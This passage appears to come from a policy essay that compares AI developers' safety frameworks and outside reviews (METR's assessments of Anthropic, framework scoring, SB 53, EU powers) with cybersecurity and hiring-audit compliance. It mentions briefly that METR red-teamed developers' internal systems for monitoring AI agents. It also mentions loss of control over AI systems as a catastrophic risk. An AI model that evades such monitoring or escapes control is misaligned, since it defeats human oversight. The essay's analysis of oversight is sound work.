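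The scores depend on the choice of criteria, which come from an earlier proposal by one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, and other colleagues. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored the companies' written frameworks, and some companies may do more than their frameworks require.

Their findings on wording depend less on the scoring. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so nobody can show that a company broke a promise to pause "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

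This complicates the prediction that plans will get ahead of practice. An AI developer can close the gap between the two by deleting a promise, as Anthropic did when it removed its general commitment to pause. Federal agencies that fell behind on zero trust didn't have that option, because OMB had told them what to plan for. A fair test in 2028 would have to measure companies against the promises they had in place in 2026, including any they have since removed.

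A company can also fail to carry out a commitment that remains in its policy. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier. This looks like an error in running a real safeguard, much like a security team missing an unpatched server, rather than a sign that Anthropic adopted the filters for appearance. But nobody could have found the problem by reading the policy, and an auditor who asked only whether the company had classifiers would have passed it.

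### Reviews that start from the company's papers

METR's reviews of Anthropic are good early evidence of what AI auditors look at. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. The evidence came primarily from Anthropic and included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

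A month later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers expected later agreements to have different terms.

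Reading documents can still expose bad reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report, so the review probably improved the document, whether or not it changed Anthropic's practice.

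METR's November assessment was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

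METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure of Anthropic's progress | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Index of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
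| The same index under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that it considered this estimate substantially uncertain.

The work also let METR compare the public August report with the private one. Anthropic had told the public that the leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two, the threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 for one of the indicators from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a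 low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against the view that they had, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

Anthropic's public statement was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it misled readers about how close the company was to two and how uncertain the measurement was. Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say with confidence which side of two a company is on. METR found the problem only because it could read the private version, which supports the view that the method of checking matters.

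The finding also came late. It concerned models from July, and by the time METR published it in November, Anthropic was about to release Claude Mythos 5.2. Such a delay matters less for an annual audit of a hospital's network, because the network changes more slowly.

So far the prediction about documents holds for most of these reviews, but METR has also red-teamed the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside their companies. These exercises are closer to trying to reach the payroll server from a marketing computer, and they show that developers will sometimes allow this kind of test.

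### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 seems at first to contradict the prediction that narrow duties hold better. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Anyone can check an employer's website for the audit, much as 18F could test a federal website for HTTPS.

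For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent).

These percentages do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

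The same discretion probably affects which results the public sees. The auditors calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to its tool, so the good results, as with security certificates, may reflect who chose to take part.

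Enforcement was weak too. A December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller found that the city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors called the city's help line with questions about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

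New York's hiring law therefore imposed a duty that was easy to test, but it was vague about who owed that duty and carried little risk of punishment. The federal requirements on IPv6 and cloud settings had already shown that a clear test is not enough without consequences. The hiring law shows that the scope of a duty also has to be as easy to check as the duty itself. California's SB 53 defines its scope better, because it identifies large developers by the computing power they use for training and by their revenue. This makes it easy to check whether a company published a framework, but checking whether the company followed it is much harder, particularly if the text says "as appropriate".

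### Grades and the word "review"

The prediction about graded scales has the least evidence so far, because the proposed AI assurance levels date only from January 2026. But companies can already use one name for very different things. Cohere and Anthropic can both say they have published a frontier safety framework, although one scored four times as high as the other. METR's lightweight reading of an internal report and its eleven-week investigation both count as outside reviews. METR states the limits of each at the top of the page, but a developer's sales staff or a journalist can leave them out, as happened with GAO's report on agencies' plans.

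Grades would help if people repeated them when citing an assurance scale. Supporters of diluted doctrines can also argue that a company at the lowest level has at least let outsiders in, and may find it awkward to stop there. In 2028, someone could easily test whether people repeat the grades by collecting public statements and sales documents that cite an assurance scale and counting how many give the level. If most do, the trouble with CISA's model came from how agencies and reporters used it, and is not a general problem with graded scales.

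### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about failures at AI developers comes from the developers. Anthropic disclosed its own classifier gap, and OpenAI disclosed the accident at Hugging Face. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports and was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He adds the condition that the company is not silently leaving out the worst, which readers can't check.

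METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much control a developer can have even when it cooperates. METR decided on its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. According to the assessment, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

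Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help its competitors, including careless ones. But the redactions would also suit a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny. A regulator bound to secrecy could read the evidence without passing it on to competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

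Insiders' figures can also measure something other than the result that matters. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a figure like this could be compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

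1. Progress depends on the computing power for training and on ideas that make better use of it. If only the ideas speed up, they have to come about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding ideas takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the pace of ideas rises with the square root of the work.
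3. Researchers therefore have to work four to nine times as fast, which is two squared to three squared.
4. Each further idea takes more work to find, so after several months the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

Cotra acknowledges that these assumptions are rough. They show why a company advertising a twelvefold gain would be describing its employees' work, not the progress of its models. The studies of multi-factor authentication showed a similar difference between single accounts and whole organisations.

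The clearest statement on the threshold came from the prospectus Anthropic filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be liable for their losses. Zinner compared three versions. The original filing of 26 October stated that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November the company removed the statement about current models and made its declaration, which rests on future models.

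Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. One may have come later, since the company had planned to publish more on acceleration. Outsiders know the conclusion but not most of the reasons for it, because the filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR had to leave out some of the forecasts it saw.

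This episode suggests that the policy was more than an empty label, since a company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to declare a worrying threshold met before its current models had clearly reached it. But the declaration committed Anthropic to less than it would have under the original policy, because the threshold no longer requires a halt. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications", which an if-then rule is meant to settle beforehand.

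Compulsory incident reporting can test the prediction about sellers' evidence more directly. In 2027, California is due to start publishing anonymised summaries of the incidents that developers report under SB 53. If those summaries contain serious incidents that no company had disclosed, the prediction will look right. If they contain almost nothing new, either the developers were already candid or the duty to report is too easy to avoid, and someone would have to inspect company records to find out which.

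### Few developers, writing their own thresholds

Thousands of organisations claim to follow zero trust, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon). With so few developers, a regulator can study each one closely instead of scoring a questionnaire, and journalists can remember what each one promised. This makes dilution less likely, because a weak adopter cannot go unnoticed among many others, as poor performers could in the chemical industry's programme.

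Having so few developers also has drawbacks. Each one has more influence over the rules, and one company's retreat can change what the others regard as normal. Stelling and colleagues warn that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall together without any company breaking its own rule. Reviewers are scarce as well. METR depends on developers for access to their models and free use of them, and it also advises the European AI Office, so it has something to lose even if nobody pays it for a review.

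Developers also write the thresholds they are supposed to obey. A federal agency could go slowly, but it could not rewrite NIST's tenets or OMB's deadlines. By contrast, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds updated since the previous report, covering both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons.

This difference makes dilution much more likely. Some changes will be improvements, since the first thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet. But a company learns that a threshold is badly designed at about the same time it finds the threshold inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

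### Rare harms and unproven safeguards

Breaches are common enough for insurers to count, but the worst harms that AI frameworks address, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system, may not have happened by the time regulators have to decide whether the safeguards work. Suppose that ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that a good framework would halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 37 per cent without the framework and 61 per cent with it, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the framework had helped.

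Dilution is more likely under these conditions, because nothing exposes a weak safeguard before it fails badly. The argument for raising the minimum is also somewhat weaker, because cutting the risk of a catastrophe by 5 per cent leaves nearly all of it, whereas preventing 5 per cent of ordinary breaches is a real gain that organisations can build on. On the other hand, people tend to accept strict rules for dangers they take seriously, as they did for oil platforms after Piper Alpha. Near misses can have the same effect without the deaths, as when OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face accident. Regulators who collect reports of near misses could learn from them in the meantime.

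Security officers also have insurance data, however imperfect, on which controls work. Nobody has comparable records for filters against weapons requests or for the monitoring of AI agents. Most developers describe safeguards against losing control of a model as directions for research, according to Stelling and colleagues. Tests can also stop being useful, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best tests of its models on research tasks had become saturated, meaning the models did so well that their scores no longer distinguished between them.

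A government therefore cannot write an AI version of Cyber Essentials with much confidence that it lists the right controls. It has to ask for "adequate" safeguards or a convincing argument, and both let the developer decide what is enough, as American employers did under civil rights law. That discretion makes dilution more likely. A rigid checklist is also riskier for AI, because companies could spend years perfecting a control that does little.

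### Regulators who can look inside

The European Commission has much stronger powers over AI developers than CISA had over agencies, which could ignore its directives. A company that refuses the Commission's requests risks a penalty, whereas METR had to rely on Anthropic's consent. These powers make dilution less likely if the Commission uses them to check safeguards in operation as well as the framework's text.

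They are also new, and the laws in California and New York give officials no similar right to test a model. A developer that sells worldwide may apply the same safeguards everywhere, in which case European inspections would also protect Americans. It could instead keep its most capable models out of Europe, or use them only inside the company, where outsiders could least easily observe them. A regulator could detect this by asking when each model first became available to most of the company's employees. Brinsa considers those dates among the most useful facts in METR's assessment because they reveal models that are in use before the public has heard of them.
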